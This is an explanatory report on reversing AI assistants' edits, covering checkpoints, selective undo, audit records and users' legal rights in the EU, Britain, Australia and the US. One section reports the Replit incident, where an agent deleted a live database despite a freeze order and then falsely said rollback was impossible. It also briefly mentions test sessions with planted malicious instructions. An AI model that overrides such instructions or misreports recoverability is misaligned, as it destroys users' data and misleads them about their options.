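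Coding tools save checkpoints automatically. Claude Code makes one at each user prompt and can later return the files to that state. According to Anthropic, as of September 2026, this doesn't restore:

- files changed by shell commands;
- edits by most helper agents;
- most changes that the user makes outside Claude Code or in another session;
- files that are links to a file stored elsewhere, which the program skips with a warning.

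Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session. By default, it deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one, so a user who stopped a session in May would probably find nothing to restore in July. Anthropic recommends a version control system such as Git for permanent history. The checkpoints in Kiro, another coding tool, last only for the current session and don't cover files outside the working folder.

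Claude Code can also rewind the conversation and leave the files as they are. *Revisable by Design* (2026) explains that software can always cut back an agent's context but can only partly reverse what the agent has done to the outside world. A user who rewinds only the conversation may no longer see an edit in the chat, even though it's still in her file.

A backup is a separate copy, ideally somewhere the assistant can't reach, so it can survive the deletion of a file and its whole history. It doesn't include anything written after it was made. If Maria's computer makes a backup at midnight, the backup won't contain a paragraph she wrote at nine and the assistant overwrote at ten.

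Some text has no earlier copy. For *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) typed drafts into a web page's formatted-text editor and closed the tab without saving. When they reopened it, the drafts were gone in all three browsers they tested.

### Removing the assistant's edits but keeping Maria's

Suppose the assistant rewrites a paragraph of two sentences, and Maria then corrects a fact in each.

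| Version | Sentence about sales | Sentence about deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Maria's original | Sales in the north fell 12 per cent, mainly because the Leeds warehouse shut for six weeks. | Customers had to wait for deliveries. |
| The assistant's rewrite | Sales in the north fell 12 per cent after the Leeds warehouse shut for six weeks. | The closure delayed many deliveries. |
| Maria's corrections | Sales in the north fell 12 per cent after the Leeds warehouse shut for seven weeks. | The closure delayed 300 deliveries. |

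A week later, she wants her own wording back, with "seven" and "300" still in it. Undoing changes from newest to oldest can't do this, because it removes "300" and then "seven" before it reaches the rewrite. She ends up with her original paragraph and its mistake about the six weeks. Restoring the version from before the rewrite has the same result.

Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem with files that an AI agent had edited. Restoring a saved copy removed the agent's edit, but in all eight tests that included later work, it erased that work too. In another test, a colleague made a Git commit (a saved set of changes) after the agent had made one. Git's usual command for undoing the latest commit then removed the colleague's commit from the project's history and left the agent's in place.

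Selective undo lets a user remove one earlier change and keep the later ones. *Undoing Actions in Collaborative Work* (Prakash and Knister, 1992) describes a method for doing this in shared documents. The software keeps a list of changes and who made them. To undo an early change, it swaps that change with each later one in turn, adjusting their positions in the document, until the early change is last in the list. The software then reverses that change.

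The adjustment matters because later edits move text. If one person inserts "x" as the fourth character of "abcd", the text becomes "abcxd". If someone else then inserts "y" at the start, it becomes "yabcxd". To undo the first insertion, the software has to delete the fifth character, since deleting the fourth would remove the "c".

This works for Maria's sentence about sales. The assistant replaced "mainly because" and Maria changed "six" to "seven", so neither change depends on the other. The software can undo the assistant's change and keep hers, producing "Sales in the north fell 12 per cent, mainly because the Leeds warehouse shut for seven weeks."

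But it can do so only if it recorded the rewrite word by word. If it recorded one replacement of the whole paragraph, "six" counts as the assistant's text too, and Maria's "seven" depends on it. Waghmare and Sufi also tried a three-way merge, which compares the file before the agent's edit, after it, and now. The merge removed the agent's edit and kept later work in a separate paragraph, but left the file unchanged when both edits were on the same line. Plain-text files often store a paragraph as a single line, so Maria might have to sort out both sentences herself. The tests used four small artificial files, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

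The sentence about deliveries is harder even with a perfect record. "300" replaced "many", a word that was never in Maria's original. The software could reasonably produce any of these:

- "Customers had to wait for deliveries," which loses her figure;
- "The closure delayed 300 deliveries," which keeps the assistant's sentence;
- "Customers had to wait for 300 deliveries," which keeps her wording and her figure but is a sentence nobody has written.

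Researchers have chosen different rules for such conflicts. Prakash and Knister's method does not let Maria undo the rewrite until she has undone "300". In *Introducing Selective Undo Features in a Collaborative Editor*, Yu (2016) wants to avoid stranded corrections, so Yu's editor hides a correction when the text it depends on disappears. Maria would get back her original sentence without the figure. *A Constraint-based Approach for Generating Transformation Patterns* (2015) explains that some other algorithms allow the user to undo any change.

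*Baseline* (Edwards and Petricek, 2025) addresses a similar problem in a system for structured data such as tables. The software can sometimes work out what a later change would have been if an earlier one had never happened, but not when, for example, the later change adds an item to a list that wouldn't have existed without the earlier one. Edwards and Petricek say there is "no objective answer" to whether their rules preserve what a user intended, and they treat the rules as definitions that should match people's intuitions. Prose is probably harder, because two edits can affect each other's meaning without sharing a word.

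The software should therefore restore the sentence about sales, but stop at the one about deliveries and show Maria the possible versions of it. The assistant could draft the combined sentence, but only as a suggestion, since she has just revoked its permission to edit.

### What the software has to record

The software has to record each change as the assistant makes it, because it can't reconstruct the changes afterwards. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back. It concludes that a system can't reverse the consequences of an action unless it recorded them when it acted.

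For the edit to Maria's sentence about sales, a useful record might look like this.

| Entry | Example | What Maria can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what made the change | The assistant, working for Maria | Find its edits without touching hers or Tom's |
| When | 14 May, 2:10 am | See which corrections came later |
| Under which permission | "Keep the report in line with the sales spreadsheet," granted 3 May | List everything else it did under that permission |
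| Old and new text | "mainly because" became "after" | Restore the old wording, unless someone has changed it again |

Prakash and Knister's method already tags each change with its author, and they suggest that software could also store the time and the reason. If the software also recorded the permission each change was made under, it could show Maria every edit made under a permission she revokes. She would also see that the assistant had changed her prose when she had only asked it to keep the figures up to date.

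Authorship isn't always clear. If Maria accepts a suggestion from the assistant, the record should list both of them, but if she pastes a sentence from the chat into the report, the software may credit her alone. The record can also keep text that people meant to remove. If the assistant takes the names of sick staff out of an appendix, the old version still contains them, so the company has to control who can read the record and let someone delete sensitive entries.

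The software should keep this record itself instead of relying on the assistant's account. UT Austin teaches that an agent's own report isn't evidence of what it did, and recommends checking a record of each action against its observed effects.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.9 per cent of practitioners asked for persistent information or audit logs. But 42.1 per cent said they sometimes cut short or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, tiredness or too much information. Users could do the same with a long log. Yu's editor lets a user select a passage and see only the changes to it, or only those by a particular author, which is much closer to what Maria needs.

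### When the effects have left the file

According to Waghmare and Sufi, something can be restored exactly only if there is a full record of its earlier state, the user can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed version. Maria's private draft can meet all three conditions, but a report that the assistant has emailed to a customer can't, even if she still has every earlier version.

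Deleting a sent message or taking down a published page may stop more people from reading it, but those who have read it still know what was in it. Maria can send a correction, which limits the harm without undoing the disclosure. The owner of a deleted database may recover all of it if a copy exists, but customers may have been unable to place orders while it was missing.

It's often hard to say in advance how reversible an action is. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 software tools into five classes, from no effect to irreversible. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 148 with AI help, agreed with the original class for only 75, and rated 67 of the others as harder to reverse. Some of the disagreement was about whether outsiders would see the result and who could carry out the recovery. A label such as "can be undone" should therefore state its conditions. Salerno and colleagues recommend that the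 permission prompt show whether and how the user can roll back an action.

### The Replit database

The Replit incident shows why users shouldn't rely on an assistant to tell them what they can recover. Jason Lemkin, SaaStr's founder, had told the agent building his app to freeze all changes. His instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters, according to SaaStr, but Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. On 18 July 2025, Lemkin announced in a post reproduced by LatestLY that the agent had deleted the live database.

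The agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work and that it had destroyed every version of the database. It was wrong, and the data was recovered. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it manually. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, which reposts a Fast Company article, credits Replit with the recovery. Slashdot's *Replit Wiped Production Database, Faked Data to Cover Bugs, SaaStr Founder Says* reports that the rollback worked. Neither Fortune nor SaaStr mentions whether any records were missing afterward.

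A rollback could have erased other work of Lemkin's. According to Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, rolling back discards all changes made after the checkpoint, including the user's own edits and any changes to the database. Lemkin had written that he and the agent improved the app's core pages shortly before the deletion, so rolling back to a checkpoint from before those improvements would have removed them.

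SaaStr says the agent couldn't read Replit's internal documentation about backups and that its false answer nearly prevented the recovery. Replit later gave the agent access to that documentation and improved the rollback system. It also separated test databases from live ones, which is the more important change because it can prevent this kind of deletion. A user in Lemkin's position should still check the recovery controls or ask the company before believing an agent that says her data is gone.

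### Does easy undo make permission unnecessary?

Maria has somewhat less need to control the assistant's permission if she can undo its edits. Prakash and Knister point out that undo encourages people to experiment, and an unwanted edit to a private draft does little harm if the software marks it and can reverse it. But one developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues relied on backups and Git to make mistakes recoverable and still preferred to delete files personally.

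The argument is weaker once other people read the work. In the earlier example, 95 per cent of edits saved Maria 2 minutes each, and each of the rest cost her 18 minutes to put right and 80 to explain to people who had read it. Suppose a perfect undo button removes the 18 minutes. If she doesn't check the edits before others read them, her average result is

0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 80 = −2.1 minutes per edit

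That's better than the 3 minutes she lost before, but still worse than blocking the edits, which costs her nothing.

She can do better by checking each edit, but this takes time too. If a check takes 30 seconds and she catches a share c of the unwanted edits before anyone else reads them, her average saving is

1.4 − 4 × (1 − c)

She gains overall only if she catches more than 65 per cent of the bad edits. Without the perfect undo button, she needed to catch about 71 per cent, so the button helps only a little. Most of the loss comes from edits she doesn't notice. If nobody else sees the draft until she has found and removed the bad edits, the 80 minutes disappear too, and the company's argument is much stronger.

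Undo also can't reverse what people have done because of an edit. If the assistant changes "sales fell mainly because the warehouse shut" to "sales fell after the warehouse shut," the board might blame the sales team and cut its budget, and restoring the original wording won't reverse that cut. The text itself becomes harder to recover with time, because Maria may have made more corrections that depend on the assistant's wording.

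When software relies on recovery instead of asking for approval, users can also lose a chance to notice that something is wrong. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent sessions and simulated saving a copy of a private file before the agent added text to it, instead of asking the user first. This removed 15 approval requests, and the simulation restored all 15 files exactly. But 14 of those requests came from sessions in which the test's designers had planted malicious instructions. The added text wasn't necessarily malicious, but without a request, the user would have had less reason to check what the agent was doing.

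Finally, the assistant still has permission to edit after a user undoes one of its changes. If it works on the report every night, Maria could change "after" back to "mainly because" on Monday and find "after" in the sentence again on Tuesday.

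## What does the law give the user?

None of the laws discussed here gives users a general right to stop an assistant's edits and keep the rest of the product. Several give part of that right, under conditions that an ordinary word processor often doesn't meet.

Suppose Elena lives in Dublin and pays €120 a year for a word processor, which she uses to write a family memoir in her spare time. On 1 July the company makes direct editing by its AI assistant the default. She can turn it off, but it turns back on every time she opens the file. She wants to keep the program and the assistant's suggestions but stop the direct edits permanently.

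### Withdrawing consent under data protection law

Article 7(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, seems to offer the switch Elena wants. It lets anyone who has consented to the use of their personal data withdraw that consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it.

But consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data. The company will probably say it has to process Elena's text to provide the service she pays for, or that it has a legitimate interest in doing so. Article 7(3) doesn't apply to either ground. Even if she clicked "Let the assistant edit", she may only have been telling the software what to do, not consenting in the GDPR's sense.

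If the company relies on legitimate interests, Elena can instead object under Article 21 for reasons relating to her own situation. The company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds that override her interests, and it would probably struggle to show such grounds for rewording a memoir. But if the company relies on its contract with her, she has no right to object under Article 21.

The GDPR also protects personal data rather than prose. Elena's memoir is full of personal data, but much of it is about her relatives. Living relatives would have to use their own rights, and the regulation doesn't cover the dead. A recipe book might contain almost no personal data.

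Even a successful claim might not get her what she wants. The assistant processes the same text whether it is suggesting wording or editing, so the company could comply by turning off the whole assistant for her. The assistant's earlier edits would stay, because withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier processing unlawful.

### The stop button in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to describing an off-switch. The people who oversee a system must be able to ignore, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar control. This applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or mark exams. The duties were postponed and now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

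Elena's word processor isn't high-risk. Even in a listed field, a system can fall outside the category if it poses no significant risk and only improves work a person has already finished. The Act's preamble gives the example of software that improves the language of existing documents. Lawmakers evidently considered polishing a draft fairly harmless.

Article 14 also gives the power to stop a system to the people responsible for overseeing it, who aren't necessarily the people it affects. If a firm uses an assistant to rank job applicants, the recruiter must be able to reject the ranking, but the article doesn't give the applicants a way to stop the system.

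### When a company changes a subscription

The EU's rules on digital subscriptions fit Elena's problem better, because the company changed the product after she had paid for it. Article 19 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) covers changes that go beyond what is needed to keep a service in line with its contract. The company may make such a change if:

- the contract allows it and gives a valid reason;
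- the change costs the consumer nothing extra;
- the company tells her about it clearly.

If the change makes the service worse for her in more than a minor way, the company must also tell her reasonably far in advance, in a form she can keep, such as an email. She can then end the contract without charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later.

If the company emailed Elena on 1 June about the change on 1 July, she would have until 31 July to leave. If she had paid her €120 on 1 January, she would have five months left at the end of July, so she should get €50 back. The company must also let her retrieve her memoir. A contract term that took these rights away in advance wouldn't bind her.

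She would still have to show that the harm was more than minor. The company could point out that she can turn editing off in a second. She could answer that she has to do so every time she opens the file, and that if she forgets once, the assistant could change a chapter. Under the directive's preamble, the harm should be judged objectively, against what is normal for services of the same kind. As more word processors edit by default, that comparison will become less helpful to her.

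Elena loses the right to leave if the company lets her keep the service without the change, at no extra cost, and the service still meets the contract. A switch that keeps direct editing off would probably be enough. Article 19 therefore gives the company a reason to build one, since a customer who has it can't leave with a refund. But the company may choose to lose Elena instead, and she can't use this exception to make it build the switch.

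She might do better to argue that the company wasn't entitled to make the change. If the contract didn't allow it, or gave no valid reason for it, she could say that the service no longer matches what she bought and ask the company to put it right. This is her best chance, under the four European laws considered here, of keeping the program without the edits. The argument is uncertain because Article 19 doesn't specify what happens when a company breaks the article's conditions, and a company can write a broad reason into the contract, such as "to improve our features".

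Two German rulings about Amazon show how much may depend on the contract. In January 2024 Amazon told its Prime customers by email that films and series would carry some advertising from 5 February unless they paid another €2.99 a month. A Munich regional court found the email misleading (LG München I, *Irreführung durch unwahre Angaben bei Änderung des Angebots*, 2025). It ordered Amazon to inform customers in writing, once the judgment became final, that it could end ad-free viewing only with their consent. Schmitz-Berndt (2026), in *Introduction of advertising on Amazon Prime inadmissible without customer consent*, says the ruling made the change itself inadmissible, but the court's orders were about what Amazon told customers.

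Seven months later a higher court dismissed a claim for damages over the same change. By January 2026, 180,306 people had signed up to that claim. According to BayObLG's *Erfolglose Klage einer Verbraucherzentrale gegen Streaming-Inhalte mit neuen Werbeformaten und Qualitätseinbußen* (2026), Amazon's implied suggestion that its contract allowed the change didn't fall under the German ban on misleading statements. The court also refused to treat the customers who had paid the extra €2.99 as one group, because it couldn't presume that the email had caused each of them to pay.

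Amazon argued in both cases that it had never promised to keep the service free of advertising. The company that sold Elena her word processor could similarly say that it sold a product whose features change, and never promised that the assistant would leave her text alone. She would have a better answer if the company had advertised that "nothing changes until you accept it".

If Elena had only just subscribed, she might have the simpler option of cancelling. EU consumers can usually cancel an online contract within 14 days, but they can lose that right for digital content once delivery begins with their consent. SCL's *Online subscription services under scrutiny* (2026) explains that the EU's Court of Justice, in a case about the broadcaster Sky Österreich, treated a streaming subscription as a possible digital service. The right can't be excluded in the same way for digital services, and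 a product is more likely to count as one the more it adapts to its user. An assistant that edits a user's documents seems to fit that description fairly well, though cancelling would mean giving up the whole product.

Ending the contract also doesn't compensate the user for harm the edits have done. ECC Finland's *Digital content and services* notes that the directive leaves such compensation to national law. If a publisher rejected Elena's memoir because the assistant had garbled a chapter, her claim for that loss could succeed in one EU country and fail in another.

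### The author's right to object

Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, an international copyright treaty, lets an author object to a distortion or other modification of her work that would harm her honour or reputation, even after she has sold the publishing rights. The treaty leaves remedies to each country, so Elena would have to rely on Irish law.

Most unwanted edits wouldn't qualify. If the assistant replaces "mainly because" with "after", it probably hasn't harmed Elena's reputation. But if it turns "my uncle was accused of theft" into "my uncle was a thief", and a local history society publishes the chapter under her name, the edit could seriously damage her reputation. The company might still argue that she made the change herself, using its tool, and that she should have read the chapter before sending it.

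The argument is even harder to make about a draft that nobody else has read. The right to integrity is therefore least useful to Elena while she is writing, which is when she most wants the edits to stop.

| European law | Against whom Elena could claim | The most she is likely to get | The main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 7(3) | The company that decides how her data is used | An end to the processing, perhaps with the whole assistant turned off | Whether the company relied on her consent |
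| AI Act, Article 14 | Nobody | Nothing | Very little, for a memoir |
| Digital content directive, Article 19 | The company that sold her the subscription | A refund for the unused months, or perhaps the old behaviour back | Whether the harm is more than minor, and whether the contract allowed the change |
| Berne Convention, Article 6bis, through Irish law | Whoever distorted the work | An order against the distorted version | Who made the edit, and whether it hurts her reputation |

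### Copilot and the consumer regulators

In the biggest legal dispute so far about an assistant in a word processor, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft in October 2025 over what it told customers when it added Copilot to Microsoft 365 Personal and Family plans, which include Word. The ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians* says Microsoft told about 2.7 million subscribers with automatic renewal that they had to accept Copilot at a higher price or cancel.

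Subscribers had a third option, a "Classic" plan that kept their existing features without Copilot at the old price. Microsoft didn't mention it in the two emails and the blog post at the centre of the case. Subscribers could find it only by choosing "Cancel subscription" and continuing to the next page.

The annual price of a Personal plan rose from 109 to 159 Australian dollars, and a Family plan rose from 139 to 179. If all 2.7 million subscribers had paid the extra $40 or $50 for a year, the total would be between $108 million and $135 million. The real loss is probably smaller, since some people wanted Copilot and would have paid for it anyway. For each breach, the court can impose a penalty of up to $50 million, three times the benefit Microsoft gained or, if it can't work out the benefit, 30 per cent of the company's adjusted turnover during the breach, whichever applicable figure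 is highest.

*Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Microsoft Corporation & Anor* (Morrissey, Mellifont and Kyung) lists three alleged misstatements: that subscribers had to accept Copilot, that they had to pay more, and that they had only two options. The first is closest to Elena's complaint. But the ACCC objects that Microsoft hid a choice, and doesn't argue that the company had to offer one. If Microsoft had never created the Classic plans, its emails might have been accurate. The ACCC warns that Microsoft alone controls which plans are available and at what price.

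About a week after the suit began, Microsoft apologised to subscribers and offered refunds to those who moved to a Classic plan (Maruccia, *Microsoft apologizes for upselling Copilot bundles, offers refunds to millions of users*). It said that "in hindsight, we could have been clearer" about the plans without AI, but it has defended the case. *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices* (2026), by the Australian law firm Maddocks, describes Microsoft's two main arguments. Microsoft says that delivering new features is the essence of a software subscription, and that Copilot was simply the next one. It also calls Classic a "retention offer" that was meant for people who were already leaving and that was due to be discontinued.

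Maddocks thinks Microsoft will struggle with these arguments, because Australian courts look at the overall impression a message gives an ordinary customer. An email that lists a customer's options but omits a cheaper one can mislead even if a later article mentions it. Maddocks's reasoning seems persuasive about the emails. Microsoft's first argument could matter more to users like Elena, because a court might accept that subscribers should expect new features and still find that the company described their options badly. As of 20 July 2026, the court hadn't ruled.

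The Italian Competition Authority (2026) opened an investigation into the same events in June. It is concerned that Microsoft gave customers unclear information and moved them to the more expensive plan by default unless they withdrew. It says the way Microsoft informed customers may be an aggressive practice that unduly restricted their freedom of choice. A finding on that point could go slightly further than the Australian case, because it would cover pressure on customers as well as missing facts. New Zealand's Commerce Commission chose not to investigate a complaint about the same practice, according to Consumer NZ, a consumer organisation.

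Even if the regulators won completely, nobody would get the arrangement Elena wants. The Classic plans removed Copilot altogether, including its suggestions. The cases are about which product people buy and at what price, and users still depend on the maker for control over what the assistant does after they buy it.

### Britain and the United States

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority opened its own investigation of the Microsoft 365 changes on 27 July 2026, according to the CMA's *Microsoft* (2026). It has made no finding and expects to give its next update by the end of the year. Annual customers who rolled on to the new plans paid £25 more than Classic would have cost. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide, without going to court, whether a company has broken consumer law, so British customers might get an answer relatively quickly. Announcing the case, a senior CMA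 official said that people should understand when they can shop around and which AI products they can choose, but she didn't discuss control over an assistant within a product.

The EU directive on digital content doesn't bind Britain, so if Elena lived in Manchester, she would rely on the Consumer Rights Act 2015. If a company has reserved the right to modify its software, the Act lets it add features as long as the software is still of satisfactory quality, fit for its purpose and as described. The Act could also help her with past edits. If software damages a consumer's device or other digital content, and reasonable care would have prevented it, the seller must repair the damage or pay compensation. A deleted chapter fits that rule more easily than a reworded sentence, and the company might dispute whether a document she wrote herself counts as digital content.

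Britain also has new rules on subscription contracts, but they aren't due to come into force until spring 2027, according to TLT's *CMA launch consumer protection investigation into Microsoft 365 subscriptions*. They cover matters such as reminders and easier cancellation, so they would help Elena leave, which she could already do.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Elena's case would be stronger than that of a user with a lasting off-switch, who could avoid the harm by using it. However, the harm from a few reworded sentences may not be substantial. She also couldn't sue under the FTC's statute herself, so she would have to sue under a state consumer law or for breach of contract. Federal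 copyright law wouldn't help either, because its right of integrity covers certain works of visual art, such as paintings, but not books.

Kim (2026) reports in *2 Microsoft Matters Could Help Shape AI Antitrust Outlook* that the FTC is also investigating whether Microsoft uses its licensing terms and the AI features in Microsoft 365 to lock in customers. Such a case could make it easier to switch to another company's assistant, but that is a different problem from stopping the assistant a user already has.

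### Why an employee has weaker claims

Maria uses the same kind of software as Elena, but her employer bought it. The digital content directive covers only contracts between traders and consumers, so she can't use Article 19. She also has no subscription to end or payment to recover. The Australian case and the British consumer investigation leave out business plans too. A freelance novelist who pays for the software herself may also be unable to use Article 19, because EU law generally treats people as consumers only when they buy for purposes outside their work.

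Maria has rights over her personal data at work, but consent is a particularly poor basis for them. European privacy regulators doubt that employees can freely consent when refusing might upset their employer, so a careful employer relies on another legal ground for processing her data. This protects Maria from being pressed into consent, but it also means she usually has no consent to withdraw. She could still object to processing based on legitimate interests. Her employer would probably answer that it needs the report corrected, which is a better reason than any company has for rewriting Elena's memoir.

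Her position as an author is weaker too. In Britain, Ireland and the United States, her employer normally owns the copyright in what she writes for her job. British law also restricts her right to object to changes her employer has authorised. If her name appears on the report, she may be able to insist on a clear statement that she didn't agree to the changes, but that wouldn't prevent the changes themselves. In Germany she would generally remain the legal author, but her employer would usually have extensive rights to use the work.

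An employer can also tell her to use the assistant. If that is a reasonable instruction under her contract, she could face discipline for refusing, whereas Elena would at worst have to find another word processor. The AI Act helps only with high-risk systems. Employers will have to inform the affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work, but they won't need their agreement.

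Employees may do better as a group. A German works council, which represents a firm's staff, has a say over technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. That could well include an assistant that logs who accepted which edit, and when. The council could then agree to the assistant only if each employee controls a setting that limits it to suggestions. A union elsewhere could bargain for the same setting even if no statute requires it.

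The employer may also gain some bargaining power. The CMA is investigating Microsoft's position in software for businesses and public bodies, including Word, according to Macfarlanes' *Getting down to business*. It has until February 2027 to decide whether to give Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let the CMA set rules for how Microsoft treats customers. The CMA could in principle require better controls over AI features, though there is no sign yet that it plans to. Those controls would probably go to Maria's administrator, who would decide whether to pass them on to her.
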